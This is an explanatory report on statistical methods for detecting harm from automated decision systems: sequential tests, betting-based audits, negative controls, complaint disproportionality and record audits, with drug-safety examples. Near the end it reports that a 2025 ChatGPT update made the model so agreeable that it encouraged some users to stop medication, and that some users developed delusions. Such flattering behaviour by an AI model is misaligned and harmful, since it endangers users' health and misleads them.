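Wald's boundary no longer applies, because choosing r after seeing the data makes the old rate look worse than it should. Statisticians instead calculate the threshold numerically. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) lists exact values for a 5% false-alarm rate. The threshold depends on the planned length of surveillance, measured in expected events. It is 3.82 if the auditor plans to stop after ten months, or 50 expected complaints, and 4.32 for 1,000 expected complaints.

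With a threshold of 3.82, the auditor would have to wait until month 7 for an alarm. The standard test can give an alarm after a single event if it comes early enough, here a complaint in roughly the first hour. Such alarms are seldom useful, but allowing them uses up part of the 5% limit on false alarms. Kulldorff and Silva therefore proposed requiring a minimum number of events. If the auditor decides at the start to ignore anything based on fewer than three complaints, the threshold falls to 3.54 and she gets her alarm in month 6. Both thresholds are calculated for continuous checking, so the false-alarm rate of a monthly check is a little below 5%.

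Such a test would detect a 50% increase in complaints about 83% of the time within the 50 expected complaints. When it did, the alarm would come after an average of 20 expected complaints, or about four months. It would almost never miss a doubling, and would detect one in less than two months on average.

Kulldorff and Silva report that the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses this test on weekly data from health records to monitor all new childhood vaccines. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests that compared illness after COVID-19 vaccination with background rates.

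These results depend on the auditor's baseline of five complaints a month, which is uncertain. If it comes from one year of records, it is based on 60 complaints, and chance alone moves a count of 60 by about eight. The true old rate could easily have been 5.65 a month, which would reduce the month 6 result to 1.94, well short of an alarm. A variant called the conditional MaxSPRT, described in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, treats both the old and the new rate as uncertain. It therefore needs more evidence before it gives an alarm, especially if the historical record is short.

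Late and corrected records cause another problem. Kulldorff and Silva count events by the date the patient received the drug, so the count for a given date is complete only after the monitoring window has passed. An agency should likewise count complaints by the date of the decision. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, events initially missing from the records can be added later without inflating the false-alarm rate. Events that are counted and later removed cause more trouble, because they may already have triggered an alarm, so the threshold has to allow for them. Medicare's nursing-home assessments could raise this problem because facilities can correct them later.

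### Would these tests have caught past harms?

Researchers have run old records through sequential tests to see when an alarm would have come. The best-known case is rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx that increased the risk of heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the timeline. US and European regulators approved the drug in 1999. In June 2000 the US regulator received results from a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on another painkiller, naproxen. Many people thought the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. A warning was added to the label in April 2002, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo confirmed the risk.

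Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, applied MaxSPRT to old data from nine US health plans. They chose five drugs with known side effects, including rofecoxib, and two drugs that should not have caused the problem under study. The data covered about eight million people over six years. The test found four of the five known side effects between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began and raised no alarm for the other two drugs.

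Rofecoxib was on the US market for more than five years, so even an alarm at the slow end of that range would have come about two years before the withdrawal. But Brown and colleagues knew which side effects to look for. In 1999, anyone without that knowledge would have had to monitor many drugs for many possible side effects. With 200 pairs of drugs and side effects and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there would have been about ten false alarms alongside the real one. Two drugs without a known effect are also too few to show that false alarms are rare.

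Other reconstructions give quite different dates for rofecoxib. Using UK records, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found a significant increase in serious heart problems two years after launch when it compared patients with themselves at other times. When it compared current users with past users, the signal took three years. The estimated increases were 83% and 18%, so the choice of comparison affected both the date and the apparent size of the harm. (This study looked for the earliest date at which the evidence would have become significant, which isn't the same as running a test with a controlled false-alarm rate.)

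*The Tell-Tale Heart* gives the earliest date, January 2000, when heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were two standard deviations above normal, eight months after rofecoxib went on sale. That alone would have been weak evidence, because the series had begun three years earlier. If monthly rates varied independently, at least one such month by then was more likely than not. The full series is more convincing because the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal, but nobody could have known that in January 2000.

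In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and early 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered patients for more than two decades before his arrest in 1998. The study used deaths among Bristol patients under one year old and Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, along with results from a group of London surgeons who performed heart surgery on adults and whom nobody suspected of having a problem.

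For Bristol, the test could have given an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart operations was available for comparison. It gave no alarm for the London surgeons. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which other patients were used for comparison. An alarm in 1985 could have saved many lives, while one in 1997 would have come only a year before his arrest. The gap came from the choice of baseline, not the mathematics of the test, and in 1985 there was no obvious reason to choose the baseline that would have exposed him.

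Sequential tests can detect a harm very quickly when it is large and comes soon after exposure. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* cites a reconstruction in which a test on the Vaccine Safety Datalink's records detected bowel obstruction caused by an early rotavirus vaccine after 2,589 doses. Harms from a benefit denial would usually take longer to detect, because falls and readmissions are common among frail people whatever an insurer decides.

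### Testing by betting

A newer family of tests does not require the auditor to set an end date. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The auditor starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets on each new result before seeing it. If nothing is wrong, the bets are fair and she gains nothing on average. If her $1 grows into a large sum, the claim is probably false.

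If the bets are fair, the probability that her $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. This result is called Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose she stops as soon as she has $20. Her average wealth can't exceed the $1 she started with, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable. But if she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, her average would be more than $1. An alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if she checks daily for decades. Her wealth when she stops is an example of an e-value, the statistical term for any nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong.

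Wald's likelihood ratio is an example of such wealth. In the complaint example with r fixed at 1.5, the auditor would have about $12 after month 5 and $38 after month 6, so she would raise the alarm in month 6. If she had bet on a tripling, she would have lost almost everything and missed the increase, though her false-alarm rate would still be under 5%. MaxSPRT's ratio does not count as wealth, because the auditor effectively places the bet after seeing the result.

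*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to check whether software treats two groups differently. Suppose an auditor receives pairs of decisions, one for an applicant from group A and one for an applicant from group B, and on each pair bets 20% of her wealth that group A fares worse. If the software denies only the applicant from A, her wealth grows by 20%. If it denies only the applicant from B, she loses 20%, and if both get the same answer, nothing changes. When both groups have the same denial rate, gains and losses are equally likely. If the software denies 30% of group A and 20% of group B, she wins on 24% of pairs and loses on 14%, and would typically turn $1 into $20 after about 240 pairs.

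An auditor who staked 90% of her money on each bet would go broke in this example, even though she was right about the software, because a single loss would cost her nearly everything she had. Chugg and colleagues therefore use a formula that adjusts the size and direction of each bet according to earlier results and never stakes more than half of the auditor's money. They also derive a limit on the expected time to an alarm, and this limit grows quickly as the gap between the groups shrinks.

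They compared the betting test with more familiar tests on stored data about credit defaults, census records and health insurance. Running an ordinary test on each new batch of decisions without correction was occasionally faster, but only with a very high false-alarm rate. Halving the significance threshold with every batch, so that a 5% limit shrinks to about 0.005% by the tenth, generally kept false alarms under control but delayed detection. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and was almost always the fastest at any given false-alarm rate.

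In another experiment, the software treated the groups equally for the first 400 steps and then switched to a biased model. The betting method still worked, but the test with the shrinking threshold exceeded its limit in a noticeable share of runs because it assumed that the order of the data did not matter. The betting method is sure to detect a difference that persists, but it may miss a temporary one.

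Exact equality is usually too strict a standard, so Chugg and colleagues also let an auditor ignore gaps below a chosen tolerance. She splits her money between two bets, one that group A fares worse by more than the tolerance and one that group B does. She raises an alarm if either bet multiplies its stake by 40.

Applying this to benefit denials would be harder than the experiments suggest. Their fairness measure compares people who truly had the same outcome, such as borrowers who would have repaid. With denied care, the auditor often can't know who needed it, for the reasons given earlier under selective labels. She could compare denial rates instead, but one group may be healthier than the other, so a difference in rates would not establish unfairness.

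*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses cases where the auditor has less access. The auditor submits test cases from a fixed pool to software already in use and stops as soon as the answers show whether the gap between groups exceeds a tolerance. Some systems reveal a score as well as a yes-or-no answer, but the paper treats tests based on scores as approximations because a gap in scores need not produce the same gap in decisions. This method could help an outside regulator who cannot obtain an insurer's records. But a fixed set of cases does not reveal whether the people using the software have changed, or whether employees follow its advice. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests to reports from affected people, which cover some of what such an audit would miss.

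### Bias can trigger an alarm too

The main objection to all these tests is that they control errors due to chance but not errors due to a bad comparison. Suppose the welfare agency makes its complaint form easier to find in the month it introduces the software, and complaints rise by 5% for that reason alone. If the agency expects five complaints a month, MaxSPRT would be very unlikely to raise an alarm in any realistic period. A national agency that expects 1,000 a month would probably get an alarm within about four months. The test would be working correctly, since complaints would be above the baseline, but the software would not have caused the increase.

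More data makes false alarms from a wrong baseline more likely. Random error in the estimated harm shrinks as the number of cases grows, but bias doesn't, so even a small upward bias will eventually trigger an alarm. Tests based on betting have the same problem, because the bettor's winnings can also grow when the baseline is wrong.

According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink ran into this problem early on, when they tested their new method on two types of whooping cough vaccine. Trials had led them to expect more seizures with the older type, but the data suggested the opposite. They checked the raw numbers from each site and found that recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. The resulting bias hid a known harm rather than causing a false alarm, and the researchers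 noticed it only because they already knew what result to expect.

### Measuring bias with negative controls

In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of check into a method. They studied the 2009–2010 swine flu vaccine using US health records. They first chose 93 negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe or hepatitis C. An accurate method should find no increase in these outcomes beyond chance, so any increase beyond that shows how biased the method is.

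They tried two methods. The first compared illness in the 28 days after vaccination with illness in the 28 days after an ordinary doctor's visit in the previous year, adjusted for age and sex. The second compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times. They repeated each analysis monthly for nine months and counted how many negative controls triggered an alarm, against a target of 5%.

| Correction | Comparison with the previous year | Comparison with the same people |
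|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated testing only (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| For bias only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| For both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

When the previous year was the baseline, correcting for bias removed more false alarms than correcting for repeated testing, and only both corrections together came close to the target. When people served as their own comparison, there was little bias to correct. Schuemie and colleagues say they would not have guessed this beforehand. The percentages are rough, since 5.4% of 93 outcomes is only five, but the difference between 26 false alarms and five is large.

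The correction, called empirical calibration, treats bias as another source of uncertainty. Schuemie and colleagues first estimate the average bias across the negative controls and how much it varies from one to the next. They then raise or lower the alarm threshold accordingly. Suppose a harm appears 10% more often than expected, and the random error is about 2%. In an ordinary test, this would be overwhelming evidence, nearly five standard errors from zero. But if the negative controls are typically off by about 10% in either direction, the combined uncertainty is slightly over 10%, and the result is unremarkable. Collecting more data shrinks the 2% but not the 10%, so a large dataset no longer guarantees an alarm.

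For a sequential test, they simulate the entire monitoring period many times with no real harm, adding a random bias drawn from this distribution at each look. They then choose a threshold that only 5% of the simulations exceed, and update the threshold as they learn more about the bias.

This works only if the bias affecting the feared harm resembles the bias affecting the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption "a leap of faith," though a smaller one than assuming there is no bias at all. It would fail if, for example, news stories about a side effect led doctors to look harder for it but not for negative controls such as bruised toes.

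Calibration also leads to more missed harms when bias is present. In the example above, where the negative controls are typically off by about 10%, a real increase of less than roughly 18% would not reliably produce an alarm, no matter how many cases the auditor had. For a common outcome such as hospital readmission, an increase of that size could affect thousands of people.

Negative controls may be hard to find for automated decisions. Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100. A welfare agency could count complaints about matters the software does not touch, such as office hours or lost mail, and an insurer could count denials in departments that do not use the software. Few agencies are likely to have 50 such categories with enough cases in each, but even a handful would be useful as a warning. If complaints about lost mail rose as much as complaints about the software's decisions,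 the auditor would have good reason to check the complaint form before blaming the software.

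## What can complaints and incident reports reveal?

Drug regulators also compare complaints with one another. Patients, doctors and manufacturers report illnesses they suspect a drug or vaccine caused, and these reports can give an early hint of a rare side effect. They don't show how often it occurs, because nobody files a report when a drug causes no trouble. Regulators therefore look for illnesses that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one product, a method known as disproportionality analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration uses it for both drugs and vaccines, according to its *Data Mining at the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research*.

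The same arithmetic works for complaints about benefit decisions. Suppose a welfare agency runs several automated decision systems, including an "income checker" that looks for overpayments. In one year the agency receives 2,000 complaints about these systems. An analyst sorts them by system and by whether the person says the agency demanded money they did not owe.

| | False debt | Any other complaint | Total |
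|---|---|---|---|
| Income checker | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other systems | c = 90 | d = 1,710 | 1,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 20% / 5% = 4

The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares:

(a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc = 4.75

The two are nearly equal when the complaint is rare. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of the odds ratio. Here the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 7.1.

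*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the most common thresholds. Analysts usually require at least three reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1. Another rule requires three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4, which measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce. The reports about the income checker easily meet both rules, with a chi-square value of about 64.

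### Why small counts mislead

Suppose the agency also has a small system for funeral grants, which drew two complaints all year, one of them about a false debt. Across all systems, 130 of the 2,000 complaints (6.5%) concern false debts, so the expected number among two complaints is 0.13. One complaint is 7.7 times that, while the income checker's 40 complaints are only 3.1 times the expected 13. The funeral system therefore looks far worse because of a single complaint. Chance alone would produce at least one false-debt complaint out of two about 13% of the time, so an agency with dozens of such small systems would see several of these flukes every year.

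An FDA white paper notes that the proportional reporting ratio makes no adjustment for small counts. Regulators therefore use Bayesian shrinkage, which starts from the assumption that a product and an illness are unrelated and moves away from it only as reports accumulate. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the FDA and the Swedish center that analyzes the World Health Organization's reports use different versions of this idea. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* uses a simple one, which adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count:

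(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

Shrinkage lowers the funeral system's ratio from 7.7 to 2.4 but barely changes the income checker's, from 3.1 to 3.0. The study also gives a formula for the lower end of the uncertainty range. For the income checker this is about 2.1, still well above 1. For the funeral system it is below 0.2, so the analyst would ignore that system for now. Shrinkage delays detection somewhat, since a new system that really is harmful also starts with a single letter.

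### What the missing denominator hides

The table counts complaints, not decisions, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the income checker is four times as likely as other systems to produce a false debt. Suppose the other systems made 900,000 decisions, so one in 10,000 led to a complaint about a false debt. If the income checker made 20,000 decisions, its rate is one in 500, which is 20 times as high. If it made 400,000, its rate is also one in 10,000, and on this evidence it is no worse than the others. Its ratio would still be 4 because it draws few complaints of other kinds. It may never delay a payment, for example.

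A system that is bad in every respect can also escape notice. If a faulty update tripled every type of complaint about the income checker, each type would keep its share and the ratio would stay at 4. A scandal involving another system can also hide a problem, an effect known as masking. If a different system drew 1,000 complaints about false debts, the share of such complaints among the other systems would rise from 5% to 39%. The income checker's ratio would fall to 0.5, making it look unusually safe. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the reports that might be causing the masking.

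They also advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of drugs. Studies that checked the ratios against measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations, even for a restricted set of side effects. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused harm. In response, 34 drug-safety experts agreed on a 14-item checklist for reporting such analyses, described in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. Whether the checklist reduces false positives is still speculative, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

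A high ratio is mainly a reason to read the reports. Drug-safety staff check whether the side effect is already known, remove duplicates, and read the individual accounts for other explanations and a common pattern. The agency's analyst would do the same with the 40 letters. If 30 of them came from people who had worked only part of the year, she would have a good idea of what to look for in the software. Robodebt's tribunal decisions were useful for the same reason.

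An agency can also fill the gap in the table more easily than a drug regulator can, because it knows how many decisions each of its systems made. It can then calculate a complaint rate instead of just a share of complaints. It still won't know how many decisions were wrong, because some people complain about correct decisions and many people affected by wrong ones never complain.

### Testing whether one group reports too often

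Dai and colleagues check whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people the system makes decisions about. Suppose one group makes up 10% of loan applicants but 17.5% of those who report a problem. Its members report 1.75 times as often as the average applicant, either because the lender harms them more often or because they are more willing to report.

To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. A ratio of 0.2 means one report for every five people harmed, counting mistaken reports as well as true ones. A group's reporting rate is its rate of harm multiplied by this ratio. Dividing by the same figures for the whole population gives

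overrepresentation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average ratio)

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate.

The analyst can measure how overrepresented a group is in the reports, but not how its report-to-incidence ratio compares with the average, so she has to assume a limit for the latter. If the group's ratio is at most b times the average, and the group is overrepresented by at least a factor β, its relative risk is at least β/b. With b at 1.25, an overrepresentation of 1.75 implies a relative risk of at least 1.4, meaning the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If b could be as high as 1.75, the same reports would be no evidence of extra harm.

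With stronger assumptions, the method can also give an absolute rate of harm. Suppose harmed members of a group report at twice the population average, while unharmed members report at the average rate. If the group reports at 1.5 times the average rate, then half of its members were harmed.

Dai and colleagues test whether a group's share of the reports exceeds β times its share of the population. Because reports arrive one by one, they use sequential tests, including a version of the betting method that starts with a separate $1 for each group. Each bet is that the next report will come from that group. If a group makes up 10% of the population and β is 2, the bet is fair when the group supplies 20% of the reports. At the largest stake Dai and colleagues allow, a report from the group multiplies the bettor's money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group supplies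 40% of the reports, $1 typically grows to $290 after about 56 reports.

The threshold is $290 because 29 groups are tested at once. If only one group were tested, it would need to reach $10 for a false-alarm rate of 10%. With 29 groups, each must reach 29 times as much to keep the chance of any false alarm below 10%. Reaching $290 takes much less than 29 times as long as reaching $10, because winnings compound.

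### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They selected COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They then compared each group's share of the reports with its estimated share of vaccinated people.

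With β at 2, the betting test raised an alarm for men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. With β at 3, it would have raised the alarm after 80 reports, on April 5. A simpler test based on a running count raised the alarm sooner, after 34 reports, on February 22, but its limit on false alarms is only approximate. A stricter version of that test took 69 reports. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst-affected group.

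These dates make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the test used only reports that mentioned myocarditis. Somebody had to suspect that condition already, and Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' published case studies from early 2021 could have raised the suspicion. Searching 1,000 conditions instead of one would raise the threshold from $290 to $290,000. In the example above, this would increase the number of reports needed from 56 to about 124, which is still manageable.

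A wider search would have a more serious problem, because the test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of vaccinated people without accounting for how often its members normally fall ill. Old people have more strokes than young people, so they would be overrepresented among reports of strokes after any vaccine, even a harmless one. Each alarm would need a second comparison, with the group's usual rate of the illness, before it could count as evidence against the vaccine.

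### Mortgage denials

The second experiment is closer to automated benefit decisions, but it used no real complaints. Dai and colleagues took 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants whom three large US lenders had turned down, and simulated which of them would complain. They counted a denial as a harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. The news outlet The Markup had already found racial disparities in that year's approvals that remained after accounting for applicants' finances, so there was a known pattern to detect. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age.

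The simulations covered three patterns of reporting. In the most helpful one, the share of rejected applicants who reported fell from 90% of those with healthy finances to 10% of those with the weakest. In another, every rejected applicant reported. In the least helpful one, applicants with weak finances were the most likely to report, and only 10% of those with healthy finances did. The table gives the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm.

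| β | Mostly applicants with healthy finances report | Everyone reports | Mostly applicants with weak finances report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

A small increase in β makes the test much slower, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low value and raising it later. Their method allows this without extra false alarms.

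The tests raised alarms soonest when the reports were least reliable, but the groups they flagged were then somewhat less harmed. The first group that the betting test flagged had an average true relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on β and the reporting pattern. The faster, approximate test did worse in one case, when β was 1.6 and the people reporting were mostly applicants with weak finances. It raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

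The simulation also shows how much the formula's guarantee depends on the assumption about reporting. When mostly people with weak finances reported, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. With β at 1.8, the formula then guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, which is not evidence of harm. The groups that the betting test flagged actually had an average relative risk of 1.76, well above the guarantee. But Dai and colleagues could calculate that average only because they had the full loan records, which someone relying on reports would not have.

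Real reports would also be scarcer. If only 1% of rejected applicants had complained, there would have been about 1,830 reports that year. That would usually be enough for an alarm with β at 1.2 or 1.4, but not at 1.8. Harm to small groups would take longest to detect, because the test finds the larger of two equally harmed groups first.

The method cannot detect a harm that falls equally on every group the analyst has defined. Robodebt's averaging hurt people with irregular earnings, so a test by work pattern would have had a better chance of detecting the harm than a test by age and sex, which might have missed it. Groups can also be defined by characteristics other than demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest that a vaccine regulator could compare manufacturing batches. A benefits agency could similarly compare regional offices or software versions.

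### Who reports, and who doesn't

Most bad reactions to drugs are never reported to regulators. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries found a median underreporting rate of 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, which found that the national monitoring program received reports of 4% of the 674 episodes over six years.

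The comparisons would still work, though more slowly, if everyone were equally unlikely to report, but reporting rates vary a lot. The middle half of the estimates in the 37-study review ranged from 82% to 98% underreporting, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. At those two rates, 100 reactions would produce 18 reports in one place and two in another, a ninefold difference even though the harm was the same. If groups of benefit claimants differed anywhere near that much, a value of 1.25 for b would be far too optimistic.

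After a news story or an official warning, more people look for the problem and connect it with the product, so reports can rise even if the harm does not. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, whose withdrawal was followed by more reports of muscle breakdown for other drugs of the same class. They add that recent studies have found this effect less important than experts once thought, and recommend checking whether the reports rose before or after the publicity.

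In the UK child benefit case, calls from affected parents had already risen sharply in September 2025, before the press covered the story. Publicity therefore cannot explain the first rise, which supports treating the calls as an early warning. With Robodebt, public criticism grew in December 2016, only five months after the online system started, so a later increase in complaints would have been harder to interpret.

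People affected by a benefit decision may also know only that an official wrote to them, not that software was involved. This problem is less common with drugs, because patients usually know that they took a pill, and often its name. Ruth Alder, the fictional nursing-home patient, never heard about the software's prediction. If she had complained, it would have been about her insurer or the home, so an analyst searching for complaints about the software would not have found hers.

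Some people harmed by automated decisions don't complain because they don't realize that anything went wrong. A rejected mortgage applicant cannot see that the bank approved someone else with the same finances, and a family may never hear about an offer of help if software wrongly screens them out.

### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021, the medical informatics researcher Peter Embí proposed applying drug safety methods to health care software. He called the idea "algorithmovigilance", after pharmacovigilance, the term for monitoring drugs. In a presentation to a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) defined it as the methods used to evaluate, monitor, understand and prevent the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. According to the Regenstrief Institute, he argued for continuous monitoring because an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people using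 it. Some later writers include more than accuracy in this monitoring. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, for example, adds complaints and the unintended exclusion of patients.

In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) call for studies after approval in different places and periods, reports from anyone in contact with the system, a shared vocabulary, investigation of causes, and public information about known harms. A report would record the software version, the data processing, other software that influenced the result, and the events leading up to the error.

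Offices need a shared vocabulary to count complaints correctly. Drug regulators use a standard dictionary of medical terms, so a reaction has the same name wherever it occurs. Without an equivalent for benefit decisions, one office could file a complaint under "false debt" while another filed the same kind of complaint under "payment query". The counts in the two-by-two table would then be wrong, and so would any ratio calculated from them.

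Investigating causes may be easier with software than with drugs. A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it to see whether the symptom disappears, then perhaps restart it to see whether the symptom returns. Neither step is conclusive, because the patient's condition changes in the meantime, and restarting the drug can be dangerous. Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the conditions of a software error and removing parts of the system to see which one caused it. If the insurer had kept the original data and that version of the software, an investigator could rerun Ruth's case with one fact corrected, at no risk to her. This would show whether the prediction changes, but not whether the employee would have decided differently.

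Other parts of drug safety transfer less well to automated decision systems, because a drug's composition normally stays the same for years, while a software supplier can change its product in a week. Suppose the income checker received an update late in the year. Before the update, eight of its 150 complaints concerned false debts, about the same share as for other systems. Afterward, 32 of 50 did. The ratio is 1.1 for the old version and 12.8 for the new one, but the annual table combines them into the ratio of 4. Separating the versions makes the fault obvious in this example, but with frequent updates, each version would have few complaints, and the ratios would again depend on small counts.

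The setting also matters more. Balendran and colleagues point out that software depends on the working practices and other computer systems around it, so the same product can be safe in one hospital and harmful in another. In the UK child benefit case, the harm came from a combination of incomplete travel data, a missing payroll check and a long letter, so blaming only the data matching would be misleading.

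The most basic obstacle is that a benefit decision usually carries no product code. Reports about drugs can include the name, dose and batch number because patients and doctors can read them on the package. An agency could print a similar code on every decision letter, identifying the system and its version, and record it with any complaint. Claimants would not need to know what the code meant, or even that software was involved. In cases like Ruth's, where an employee makes the final decision after seeing a prediction, the letter would need the code too.

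### Turning reports into action

Even well-organized reports can have little effect if nobody is required to review them as a whole. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting process in which people describe their experiences with one specific system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the software, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

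Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many unrelated systems. These stories can show what kinds of failure occur, but there are too few about any one system to reveal a pattern in its decisions.

Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast two US reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analyzing them together. Officials who monitor the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for unusual numbers of similar reports and seldom focus on a single one. A benefits agency that resolves complaints one at a time resembles the consumer bureau, and could refund every person who complained about a false debt without changing the software that produced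 the debts.

Publicity sometimes brings separate reports together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread quickly on social media, and the company reversed the update about a week later. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, but no similarly quick reversal followed. Dai, Raji and colleagues think this second problem was probably more complex, but they suspect that separate personal stories were also less persuasive than thousands of people posting about the same fault at once. If so, any harm that develops slowly is less likely to prompt a quick response.

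A more deliberate example is FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Many drivers already believed that the companies underpaid them. Dai, Raji and colleagues report that the combined figures helped drivers organize and influenced legislation. But unlike a patient recovering from a broken hip, drivers have pay records and a continuing reason to take part.

As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI. They warn that people may not know about such a system or may find it too burdensome to use, and that organized groups may flood it with false reports. They also warn that a developer that runs its own system can ignore or conceal the results, while an outside charity may run out of money. The proposal is promising but largely untested. For benefit decisions, the best administrator would probably be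 a regulator that can collect complaints and demand to know how many decisions were made.

Reports work better for some harms than for others. Cutroneo and colleagues consider them most useful for events that are rare but often caused by drugs when they do occur, such as certain severe skin reactions. They recommend health care records for heart attacks and cancer, which are common even without the drug. In benefit decisions, a demand to repay money that someone never received is like the skin reaction, because the person can see that the demand is wrong and who sent it. A fall three weeks after leaving a nursing home is more like a heart attack, so an analyst would have to look for an excess of such falls in the records of everyone whose coverage ended.

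## What can audits of administrative records show?

To recognize an excess of falls, an analyst needs an estimate of how many would have happened anyway. Agencies and insurers already hold many of the necessary records because they need them to pay bills and settle appeals. An auditor can use these records to decide a sample of cases again, to compare people who got the same score from the software, or to follow people after a decision to see what happened to them. Each method can miss serious harm, for different reasons.

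### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct check is to pick decisions at random and have experts decide them again. Unlike appeals, a random sample includes people who never complained, so its error rate is an estimate of the error rate for all decisions.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) used this method. Fifteen of the largest insurers, with nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, listed every denial they issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. The auditors sampled 250 denied requests for prior authorization and 250 denied payments for care patients had already received. They removed 70 cases that did not qualify, such as duplicate bills, which left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials.

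Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each file. If a case depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. One physician could uphold a denial, but three had to agree to find that the patient had needed the care, followed by another check of the coverage rules. This procedure favored the insurers in close cases.

Even so, an estimated 13.3% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so original Medicare would probably have paid. That was about 1,600 denials in one week, or 85,000 a year if every week was similar. Of the denied payment requests, 18.1% met both Medicare's rules and the insurers' own billing rules.

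The files also revealed reasons for denials that denial rates alone would not have shown. Insurers had often applied criteria that Medicare does not use. One refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another refused inpatient rehabilitation after surgery on a broken femur, arguing that a nursing facility or care at home would be enough. The physicians disagreed because the patient needed to be examined by a rehabilitation doctor at least three days a week.

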